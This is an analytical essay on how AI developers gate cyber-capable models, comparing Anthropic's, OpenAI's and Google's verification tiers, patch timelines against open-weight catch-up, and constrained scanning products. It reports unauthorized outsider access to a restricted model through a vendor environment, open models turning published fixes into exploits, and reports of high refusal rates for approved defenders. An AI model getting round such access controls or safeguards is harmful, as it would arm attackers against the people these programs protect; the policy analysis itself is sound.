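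In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported independent tests on three new ranges with stronger security measures. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on them, though neither model completed the hardest range. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, so AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held while the skill available to anyone had risen. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag in general ability. On the day its weights came out, K3.1 Pro was level with a closed model released 64 days earlier.

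### The forecast in December

Anthropic's 6-to-12-month period began only on December 2, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast. OpenAI had arguably reached the predicted level before Anthropic made the forecast. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* relays the skeptics' point that GPT-5.5 equaled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, while an updated Mythos Preview completed it in 6. OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed it in 7 of 10.

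Counting Moonshot, there is good evidence for two other companies, which is fewer than the "many" in the forecast. Z.ai and DeepSeek may be close, but the results that suggest this come from Z.ai itself and from Moonshot. However, the danger Anthropic was warning about, a model of roughly this level that anyone could download and strip of its safeguards, arrived five months after the forecast, a month before the earliest date in it.

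### Seven months against the speed of repair

The first Glasswing members got access to Mythos Preview on April 7, 211 days before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. That is a reasonable value for *L*, at least for the skills AISI tested.

Anthropic's average of two weeks for severe flaws is an optimistic value for *p*, and the 87 days that Moody's found for known vulnerabilities is a rough guide to *i*. Patching and installing then take 101 days, so a defender had to find a flaw by July 26 for most users to be safe by November 4. If maintainers needed the full 90 days that Anthropic then allowed them, the deadline was May 11. Neither date allows for the wait for triage, which was often long.

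The roughly 150 organizations that joined in June were too late to fix any flaw on the slower schedule. Those admitted through Anthropic's wider program on October 6 had 29 days, less time than installation alone takes. Most reports of flaws in open-source software also went out after the May update, and by November maintainers had patched only about an eighth of all the flaws reported to them. So the head start was probably long enough for companies that found flaws in their own products early and could push out updates themselves, but it was too short for much open-source software.

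A developer can also waste part of its lead by delaying a model's release. Each week that OpenAI delayed Astra in August, rival models came closer to matching it, while outside defenders gained no extra time to use it.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who may be able to work out the flaw from the corrected code before users get the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits would have needed only one click from a victim. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was a controlled test and that Firefox has over 200 million users.

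Exploiting a flaw that a fix has already revealed is easier than finding an unknown one, so attackers do not need a Mythos-class model to do it. By October, a model that Barry placed 6 to 7 months behind the frontier could exploit such flaws. The head start had therefore ended before K3.1 Pro appeared for flaws with a public fix that users have not installed. A shorter *i* protects those users, but restricting the best models for longer would not help them.

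Defenders get a new head start each time they receive a stronger model first. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved defenders stronger models than K3.1 Pro, and open models will need some months to match those too. But each new model adds flaws to a backlog that defenders haven't finished repairing. If repairs usually take longer than open models take to catch up, attackers will get each new level of skill while many of the flaws it can find are still unrepaired.

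### Twice as many flaws, and twice as many exploited

By mid-November, public records listed more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities for 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

If the number of recorded flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share of them, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. In 2026, 1.4% of recorded flaws comes to about 1,400. The same share of the 2025 total, which was below 50,000, is fewer than 700. The 2026 count of exploited flaws will probably grow, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn.

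This does not show that AI caused the additional attacks. VulnCheck's claim is about who finds flaws, and many of the finders are defenders. Attackers may have used their usual tools on a longer public list of flaws, in which case some of the increase is a side effect of defenders' own discoveries. Still, the share would have fallen by half if attackers could handle only a fixed number of flaws, so they must have exploited more than before, whether because they used AI, had more people, or found as many easy targets per hundred flaws as in earlier years. A count of flaws also does not measure damage, since some flaws affect far more machines than others.

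Attackers exploited two of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general rate. The numbers are small and most of these flaws are recent, so the difference is only weak evidence that attackers exploit flaws from Glasswing less often.

It is uncertain whether the surge in newly discovered flaws will end. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of critical disclosures that strained the specialists who respond to security incidents. He reads the strain as a sign that the system is working, as more people and money go into patching, and expects the number of new flaws to level off, but only after a long time. If it does, repairs made during a head start will have lasting value, because they reduce a limited stock of old mistakes. Mozilla's findings in Firefox rose tenfold with Mythos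 Preview, which suggests that the number will not level off soon.

### The defender's window and Saxe's objection

OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window". Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, defines this as a limited opportunity to give defenders advanced AI and strengthen protections before advanced offensive capabilities become widely available. OpenAI had already described the window as "narrowing" in August.

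OpenAI gains from the idea of a head start because it sells models to defenders, but AISI, which has nothing to sell, reasons the same way and describes the open-weight lag as time to prepare. The V8 test supports them both. In July, an attacker with the best open model could not complete any of the test's exploits, while the strongest closed models completed about half. Defenders with access to those closed models therefore had, for a while, a capability that attackers relying on open models lacked. Repairs made in that time also protect people outside the program, because everyone who uses a library gets its fixes.

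The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release, Papadatos, who points out that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. If both got a new model on the same day, the crew would probably use it first.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks restriction makes everyone less safe. Attackers already have open-weight models a few months behind the best, and they can make these more useful for attacks than a closed model by removing the safety training and training them further. They have little reason to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse and block them. Restricting closed models therefore hinders defenders much more than attackers.

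Saxe also expects defenders to gain more from AI when both sides have it. They outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Skilled, well-funded attackers can already get into any organization they choose, so a better model helps them less. AI that writes convincing scam messages has been available for years without transforming crime. Attackers also often get in through neglect, such as outdated software or accounts with no second login step, which organizations could use AI to fix.

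He would end restricted access but keep some blocking of harmful outputs. He wants frontier cybersecurity abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring, detection of abuse and a fast response. He also wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. Otherwise, he fears, much of the democratic world will run its servers with models under China's indirect control, which he considers a greater danger than the help attackers would get from the American ones.

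Both sides accept that the lag is a few months. They disagree about whether defenders can do enough in that time to justify excluding most defenders from access. Saxe's claim about open models was weaker than it sounds when he made it on July 1, because the best open models were far behind on the skill that made Mythos Preview alarming. K3.1 Pro has since made his claim much stronger for models of that level. He also remarked in July that the sky had not fallen, but that was before the October wave and before anyone could download K3.1 Pro.

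The argument that restricted access gives defenders a head start is weakest on who can use it. In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that restricted access buys time, but notes that it mainly helps companies that can afford compliance contracts, while the open-source projects they depend on have no budget for them. Even approved users do not always get full help. Axios reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates.

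### Observations that would decide between them

Moonshot's release on November 4 lets researchers test whether the head start helped. Defenders had scanned some important software with restricted models for months before that date, and some not at all. Researchers could count the newly discovered flaws that attackers exploit in each group and compare the counts with those from earlier years, although one month of data is too little to draw a conclusion. A rise only in the unscanned software would suggest that the head start worked, while a rise in both groups would mean that repairs came too slowly. If neither rises in the year after the release, Saxe's view that attackers gain little from such models becomes more convincing.

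Reports on real attacks could show which models the attackers used. If attackers nearly always used open-weight models, even when closed ones were clearly better, restricting closed models prevents little. Repeated attempts to get into trusted access programs with false or stolen identities would suggest that the restrictions do hinder attackers, because they would not go to that trouble for something they could download.

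The harm from excluding organizations is measurable too. Thousands of them first got strong models when Anthropic released Fable 5 or when the access programs widened. If they then began closing severe flaws much faster, the months of waiting did them substantial harm. But if their repair times barely changed because they lacked staff, giving them Mythos Preview in April would not have made them much safer.

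## How a company decides who is a trusted defender

Anthropic picked the first users of Claude Mythos Preview by hand. A company can do that for fifty well-known organizations, but a program for thousands of defenders needs rules that staff can apply to strangers. Since April, Anthropic had also run the Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models for security teams that applied and passed a check. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, Anthropic merged this program with Glasswing and invited applications for its strongest models.

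### One applicant's path through the gate

A ten-person firm that runs penetration tests for clients might want Red Team Access, the middle of three tiers in Anthropic's verification program, because Claude keeps blocking its work on exploits. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's help page for applicants, an administrator of the firm's account has to file the application. That person must show a passport or similar photo ID and give the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and may also have to take a live selfie.

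The firm then describes what its team does and how it will use Claude. It also gives its word that it has certain security controls. Staff must log in with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical key, that a fake login page can't capture. They must use company accounts on devices the firm controls. The firm has to restrict outgoing network traffic, run background checks, and replace its API keys (the long passwords that programs use to reach the model) at least every seven days. Most of these controls keep thieves out of an honest firm's account, and only the background checks screen the firm's own staff.

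Anyone can make a declaration, so Anthropic also asks for evidence of experience. A testing firm needs only one strong item, such as a recent credit in the CVE catalog for finding a flaw, or a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without one must supply four weaker items: a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers links it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

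The company aims to decide within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. An applicant that already qualifies for the lowest tier, Defense Access, gets that tier while it waits. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

After a firm is approved, its administrator still has to set up a separate workspace to get the special access. The administrator may add only members of the team named in the application, up to 75 people. Every administrator of the account counts toward the limit, and if the firm exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number comes down.

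At this stage, the firm may use the model only on its own systems, which is of little use to a business that tests its clients' systems. Client work needs a second approval, which has a target turnaround of about a week. With that approval, the firm's own staff operate the model, and clients receive only finished work that those staff have reviewed. Serving clients without this approval is grounds for removal. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

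### What Anthropic's three tiers unlock

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Work it unlocks | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malicious software, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Authorized penetration tests, imitating attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
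| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced weekly | The controls described above | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

All three tiers include the same models, among them Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's safeguards block different tasks in each tier. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can therefore apply to use a model unavailable to the public, but exploit development requires the next tier, which is closed to individuals. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

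From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require its members to use phishing-resistant login, and long-lived API keys will no longer work.

Running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organization for the top tier. Anthropic says a power company that wants to protect its own grid belongs in Defense Access. Specialized Access is for a team whose job is to attack such a grid with permission. That team has to show that it is authorized and list what it cannot do under Red Team Access.

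### Grounds for refusal and the US government's part

In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the reasons an organization might not get access. Its main business may not be cyber defense, or Anthropic may be unable to confirm the organization's identity. It may operate in a country where the authorities could force it to hand over its access, or where there is a high risk that someone will divert the model to other uses. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capability on. Higher tiers of access have stricter requirements.

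An honest applicant can answer the first two doubts with evidence, but it can do little about its location or customers, however good its security is. A contractor that only defends military networks does the kind of work the program exists to support, yet it falls into the group that Anthropic treats with more caution.

For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every applicant "in depth in collaboration with the US government". The help page doesn't name an agency, list the government's criteria or explain what happens if Anthropic and the government disagree. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) also describes the vetting as joint. Anthropic also worked with the government before enlarging Glasswing in June.

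Existing members of the Glasswing pilot move into this tier without a new approval for current models, so the strictest review falls on newcomers. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, in the US and abroad. The US government therefore helps decide whether testers at a foreign bank or grid operator may use the model.

### OpenAI's program, from one identity check to Blue and Red

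OpenAI began with a lighter check. When it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, along with the model GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that its automated monitors might interrupt honest security work. A person could reduce these interruptions by proving their identity. Willison (2026) describes the check as a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only part of the program.

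A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding trusted access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It can look for flaws and malicious behavior in a finished program without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Willison noted that people who wanted the best tools still had to fill in another application form after the self-service identity check.

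OpenAI described three levels of access in the program for GPT-5.5: the public model, the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, and a separate cyber model for authorized attacks. In June, OpenAI also let vetted security vendors use GPT-5.5 in services for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

In August the upper two levels became Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refuses some requests because of its training. Red adds access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI tested the models on requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with public access and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed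 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

These figures come from OpenAI's own test, which leaves out the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for. But they show that Blue offers little to someone who needs to write exploits, and that Red's main benefit in August was permission to do such work. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits in one test, but worse at finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributed the weaker result to the model's shorter reports.

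The gap in skill has since grown. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced features at first. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November. Shao reports that, according to OpenAI, it is better than Astra at most cyber tasks. OpenAI's researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

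OpenAI's help page, OpenAI, gives the following rules for each model.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
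| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Access only with a separate approval |

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, it said it would give all Red customers access to the model within weeks. An approved organization must first complete a security setup, and its programs can reach the model only from approved network addresses.

OpenAI's application process is much like Anthropic's. A company's administrator submits the application, describes the company's work and, after approval, must turn on access for particular people or projects. OpenAI may ask for proof of identity or other "trust information". It then weighs the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

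Individuals can apply only for Blue. In August OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but by late autumn only a few people held Red, as exceptions. An individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. If someone no longer has a qualifying key registered, OpenAI can remove their approval, and they then have to verify their identity again and reapply. Support staff cannot overrule a failed verification or say which check the person failed.

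OpenAI also found a technical fault in its own verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologized and told their owners to apply again. It did not say whether the fault had let in people it should have rejected, but asking the owners to reapply suggests that it no longer trusted the original checks.

### Google's program, and how the gates differ

Google opened a similar program, the Fairwind Program, on September 2. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reports that it had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. It first offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a relatively cheap model for finding and repairing flaws. By November, Google had also begun offering vetted defenders its much stronger Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails,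 according to Shao.

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organization's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their internal security teams, must track what those employees do, and cannot share or resell the model. Organizations apply through their Google Cloud account team, so applicants are usually existing customers. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, take applications from individuals.

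In April, OpenAI's program was broader than Anthropic's. By December, which one was broader depended on what the applicant wanted. An independent researcher approved by both companies gets Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 with fewer blocks on defensive work. At OpenAI, the same person gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol but has the same safeguards as the public on GPT-6.2 Astra. The programs differ because Anthropic gives every tier its strongest models and varies the permitted tasks, while OpenAI also reserves some models for the higher tier. It is harder to compare how much help each company's users get, because Anthropic has published nothing comparable to OpenAI's completion rates.

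In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and wanted to automate the decisions over time, but its current factors include an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity generally, which is a matter of judgment. Anthropic made no such promise, but its list of acceptable evidence for Red Team Access now gives applicants a more concrete idea of what to prepare. Its grounds for refusal still leave the company discretion.

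### What a successful check establishes

An identity check can show that the applicant is the person on the passport, and a business check can show that the firm exists. A company email address is evidence of an employer. Credits and certificates show that someone has the relevant skills and has used them responsibly before. None of these checks shows what the applicant plans to do next.

Intent is much harder to verify, because security work is dual use. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. But the team itself gives this confirmation, so a dishonest team could give it too.

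Verification can still discourage misuse. A user who has shared their passport and their employer's name knows that the company can trace an attack back to them, and has a career to lose. This should deter an ordinary professional, but it should have much less effect on a spy protected by a government or a criminal with a false identity.

The check also doesn't cover everyone who gets access. Anthropic verifies the organization and the person who files the application. For an in-house red team, it asks for the team's name, leader and approximate size. The organization's administrators then decide who gets access, and they can add colleagues later without reapplying. Anthropic is in effect trusting the customer to hire well. A trustworthy employee can also become disgruntled, or leave and be replaced, after the review.

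Stolen accounts are a separate problem, because a thief benefits from the owner's good record. Hardware keys help against a thief who has only the password, but they offer less protection if someone has taken over the approved user's computer, so the top tier also requires managed devices with malware protection. OpenAI said in April that it may know less about who is using a model, and why, when customers reach the model through another company's platform. Anthropic does not offer Specialized Access through such platforms.

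A simple calculation shows why the size of a program matters. Suppose that each approved user has the same small chance *q* per year of misusing the model or losing control of their account, independently of the others. Among *n* users, the chance of at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one bad user is about 2.5% among the 25 users allowed in a Specialized organization and 7% among the 75 in a Red Team organization. In a program with 5,000 users, it is over 99%. This value of *q* is invented. Better checks would lower *q*, but no realistic check would make it zero. A small program may have no bad users, but a company running a large one should expect some and must find them through their behavior. This is one reason Anthropic by default requires participants to let it retain their data.

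### Outsiders with access to Mythos Preview

According to a Bloomberg report relayed in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview without authorization on April 7, the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. They had used the model regularly since, though reportedly not for cybersecurity.

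Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company saw no sign that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the announcement, according to Fortune (2026). The speed of the leak did not surprise David Lindner, a security executive Fortune consulted.

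A stricter application form would not have stopped these people, because none of them had passed a customer check with false papers. A developer's contractors need access for their own work, so restricting access also depends on the controls placed on them. The group's two weeks of regular use are more worrying than its first entry, because they suggest that Anthropic had either not noticed the group or not managed to shut it out, even though it had only about 50 approved organizations to monitor. There is no report of an attack resulting from the leak, but the evidence that the group's use was harmless comes from a single unnamed person.

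### Who has to wait

Vetting would raise a question of fairness even if it kept out every attacker, because a developer's safety decisions also affect competition among its customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new center of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders may use the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but access to models now matters too. A firm that gets a restricted model early can offer better services than a rival still waiting for a decision.

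The advantage may be large. According to Claims Journal, a survey of some Glasswing partners found that they had discovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. They could have found many of these with public models, but organizations outside the program could not use Mythos Preview to check their own software.

Independent researchers face the strictest limit, because neither Anthropic's Red Team Access nor Daybreak Red accepts applications from individuals, even though many of these researchers find flaws for a living and prove their findings with exploits. Founding a company might not help, since a one-person firm without a strong credential of its own would fail Anthropic's requirement of two certified testers.

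Small organizations can get access more easily than in April, but the documentation requirements favor large ones. An in-house red team has to document its employer's security program, for example with a security certificate or a bug bounty program (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least a year. A hospital with two security staff is unlikely to have either, but it would probably need only Defense Access, which doesn't require them.

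Organizations outside the United States depend on decisions made there. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic considers whether a foreign government could compel access. But the Financial Times reported in June that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had received Mythos Preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). An ordinary company in a country with poor relations with the United States has much less reason to expect access.

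Open-source maintainers are now held back more by a lack of money and time than by a lack of permission. They may apply for Defense Access as individuals and normally get a decision in two days. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the model's starting price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is about a third of what Mythos Preview cost after the free credits ran out, but a volunteer without a grant still has to pay it.

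### The companies' replies

OpenAI accepted part of the objection in April, before most critics had made it. It wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that verification should replace arbitrary choices. This is a good answer for Daybreak Blue, where anyone in a supported region can take the same identity check, but not for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI first offered to a small number of customers it selected. When OpenAI restricted Astra, it admitted that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work.

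Anthropic says it designed its program to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can". It also says most people don't need the program. Its public models can review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts, and the company considers Defense Access enough for most operators of critical infrastructure.

The companies also offer help that does not depend on an applicant's skill with the model. On October 8, Anthropic announced the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which provides its engineers, models and threat research to the people who protect the control systems of power grids, water supplies and transport. Anthropic acknowledged that these defenders and open-source developers have "faced severe resource shortages". Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics in the United States. According to Flynn, the clinics have given free support to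 more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities.

These replies address the concern about cost better than the concern about control. Rejected applicants can correct their applications and try again, but the companies' help pages describe no way to appeal to anyone outside the company. The pages also give no figures on how many applicants each company refuses, or how refusals vary by country and size of organization. Publishing these figures would reveal little to attackers and would let outsiders see whether companies refuse small and foreign defenders more often than large American ones with similar security.

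The harm of refusing a defender also depends on what they can use instead. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable in November, an independent researcher rejected by both companies can now use a model with skills like those of Mythos 5, but needs enough computing power and has to run it without the companies' support.

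## Giving defenders the results without the model

A company can have Anthropic's restricted model search its code for flaws without passing any of these checks. On August 21, 2026, Anthropic began running Claude Mythos 5 inside its code scanner, Claude Security. The customer chooses the code and receives a list of findings, but never exchanges messages with Mythos. Any organization on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can turn on the scanner. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the scans require no approval from the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic also said it was working with security vendors to build Mythos 5 into their own tools.

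### Why a fixed task lowers the risk

Anthropic argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access to a model and can try to steer it toward harm. A user with direct access can ask for a patch, then for an exploit of the same flaw, and can reword the request if the model refuses. In a product with a fixed task, the vendor writes the instructions and the customer gets one kind of output. Anthropic's example is a repair tool that runs Mythos in the background and returns suggested patches. The customer has no way to ask the model for an exploit, though it may be able to write one for each flaw it patches.

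Giving defenders a model's results without access to the model avoids much of the dual-use problem. If the product never delivers exploits, nobody has to guess why a user wants one. This approach also helps defenders who would not know what to ask the model. A hospital that already uses a security product can benefit when the product gets a stronger model, without hiring anyone to operate it.

Customers still have some influence over the model through the interface. In Claude Security, the model reads the code they supply, any documents they add about their systems, and the notes that guide the scan, which they can edit. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to check that the model stays within its task. It gave no measurements to support its judgment that the risk is "much lower".

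### One scan, from repository to repair

Suppose an insurance company wants to check the website where its customers file claims. An administrator turns on Claude Security. If the code is on the hosting service GitHub, the administrator also installs an Anthropic app there and chooses which repositories (collections of code) it may read. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a project can include up to eight repositories.

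Claude reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes how the company runs the software, who can reach it and which risks the company accepts. The insurer's staff can correct the threat model, for instance by adding that one page can be reached only from inside the office. The first scan takes several minutes to several hours. Mythos follows data from file to file, because some flaws appear only when several pieces of code work together. Claude then reviews its own findings critically before showing them to anyone.

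If the claims page inserts customers' input unchecked into a database command, an attacker with a login could read and change other people's data. Under Anthropic's definitions, this flaw is "high" rather than "critical" because the attacker needs a login. The finding includes the file and line numbers, an explanation of the flaw and how an attacker would exploit it, the model's reasoning for why it is real, and a recommended fix.

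An employee who clicks "Fix" opens Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a model writes the patch. Here the employee talks to a model directly, so Anthropic offers only the models that the insurer can already use there, and the scan gives the insurer no further access to Mythos. A person must review and approve the patch before anyone applies it. Claude later checks the changed code and marks the finding as fixed if the repair worked.

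This arrangement keeps Mythos away from unverified users, but it can leave a weaker model to write the patch. The faulty patches that Mierczuk and colleagues studied came from models below the Mythos class. The repair advice in the finding may help a weaker model, but Anthropic has not published a test of this. A scan that finds nothing also does not guarantee that the code is safe, because two scans of the same code can return different results.

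### What vendors may build on Mythos

The rules Anthropic published in October divide the services other companies can sell into three categories. The table shows how their status had changed by early December, according to Anthropic.

| Category | What the customer gets | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work, such as a report or patched code, from a vendor whose own staff operate the model | Open to applications | Open to applications |
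| Constrained product | A tool built on the model, without any way to direct the model or see its raw output | Closed | Open for Defense Access, if the vendor allows data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Any other tool, such as one that passes the customer's own instructions to the model | Closed | Closed |

A tool counts as a product even if the customer can only start it or change its settings. Claude Security is a constrained product by this definition.

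Anthropic did not explain why it opened only managed services at first. It probably did so because a person at an approved firm reads each result of a managed service before the client does, and may notice if the client asks about a system it doesn't own. A product can deliver thousands of results that nobody at the vendor has read. The product's software has to prevent misuse, so Anthropic has to assess the software as well as the firm. This would also explain why Anthropic first opened constrained products for its lowest tier, in which the model does the least offensive work.

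The delay also gave Anthropic a commercial advantage. It had sold Mythos scans to its own customers since August, but in October a vendor that wanted to offer a similar scanner could still only register its interest. Some vendors already had products using weaker models. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* listed CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz as companies integrating Claude Opus 4.7.

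### OpenAI's security products

OpenAI had taken a similar approach with GPT-5.5 in June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) explained that approved vendors would have direct access to the model, and their customers would benefit from it without having access themselves. A vendor applies, and if its product suits the program, OpenAI's engineers help build and test the product, including its safeguards.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to Claude Security is Codex Security. It also writes a threat model, looks for flaws, checks whether an attacker could reach the affected code, then drafts and tests a patch. The hosted version includes Daybreak Blue access. OpenAI's *Codex Security* specifies that this access works only inside the product and not through the API, much as Anthropic confines Mythos to the scan. But Blue covers general-purpose models, whereas Claude Security gives customers findings from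 a model most of them could not otherwise use.

Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersécurité : OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) describes two more tools that OpenAI introduced in November. Daybreak Defense Factory analyzes flaws and prepares patches for developers to examine. Daybreak Red Team, which is separate from the Daybreak Red access tier, runs penetration tests on web applications. One AI agent coordinates the test, a second group looks for ways to attack and checks whether the flaws are exploitable, and a third group reviews the results. Selected customers have early access.

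Daybreak Red Team gives customers the results of offensive security work without giving them an offensive model. An agent could still stray into a system that nobody authorized it to test, so OpenAI runs the tests in isolated environments and uses a system called Guardian to check that the agents stay within the agreed scope.

### What a finding tells an attacker

A finding can be nearly as useful to an attacker as to the owner of the code. Each finding in Claude Security has a field called "How the attack works" and may include a diagram of the attack. OpenAI's *Codex Security setup* lists code excerpts and validation steps among the contents of a finding. Developers need these details to judge whether a flaw is real and to test the repair, so a vendor can't leave them out. Patches also reveal flaws, as Lee's test with Firefox fixes showed. Withholding the exploit therefore gives limited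 protection once an attacker has the finding or the patch.

Companies also copy findings to other systems. Claude Security can send new findings to the workplace chat service Slack or the task tracker Jira, where an intruder might find a list of the company's unrepaired flaws. Some employees can also see findings about code that they can't open on GitHub. Anthropic lets a company limit who may view or manage each project, but the company has to protect the copies it sends elsewhere.

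Strict secrecy about findings would also do harm, because other organizations may have the same flaw. Anthropic at first restricted what Glasswing members could share. In May it began letting them warn others who might be exposed, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the change came amid pressure from lawmakers. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

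### Whether the customer owns the code

A detailed finding does little harm if it goes only to the people responsible for the code, so it matters whose code a customer may scan. Anthropic's terms allow customers to scan only code that they or their company own and have the necessary rights to scan. The terms forbid scanning open-source projects that are not part of the company's own codebase.

The technical checks are weaker than this rule. For code on GitHub, an owner has to install Anthropic's app. An October version of Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* also describes a check that each user's GitHub account belongs to the organization that installed the app. For most other hosting services, the customer enters the repository's address and an access token that can read it. These steps show that the customer has access to the code, but that can include code it doesn't own, such as software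 it licenses from a supplier.

Otherwise, Anthropic relies on the customer's promise and on the possibility of investigating later. It does not offer Claude Security with zero data retention, under which it would keep no customer data. A registered business that scanned a rival's code would risk leaving evidence under its own name, but someone using a stolen account would not.

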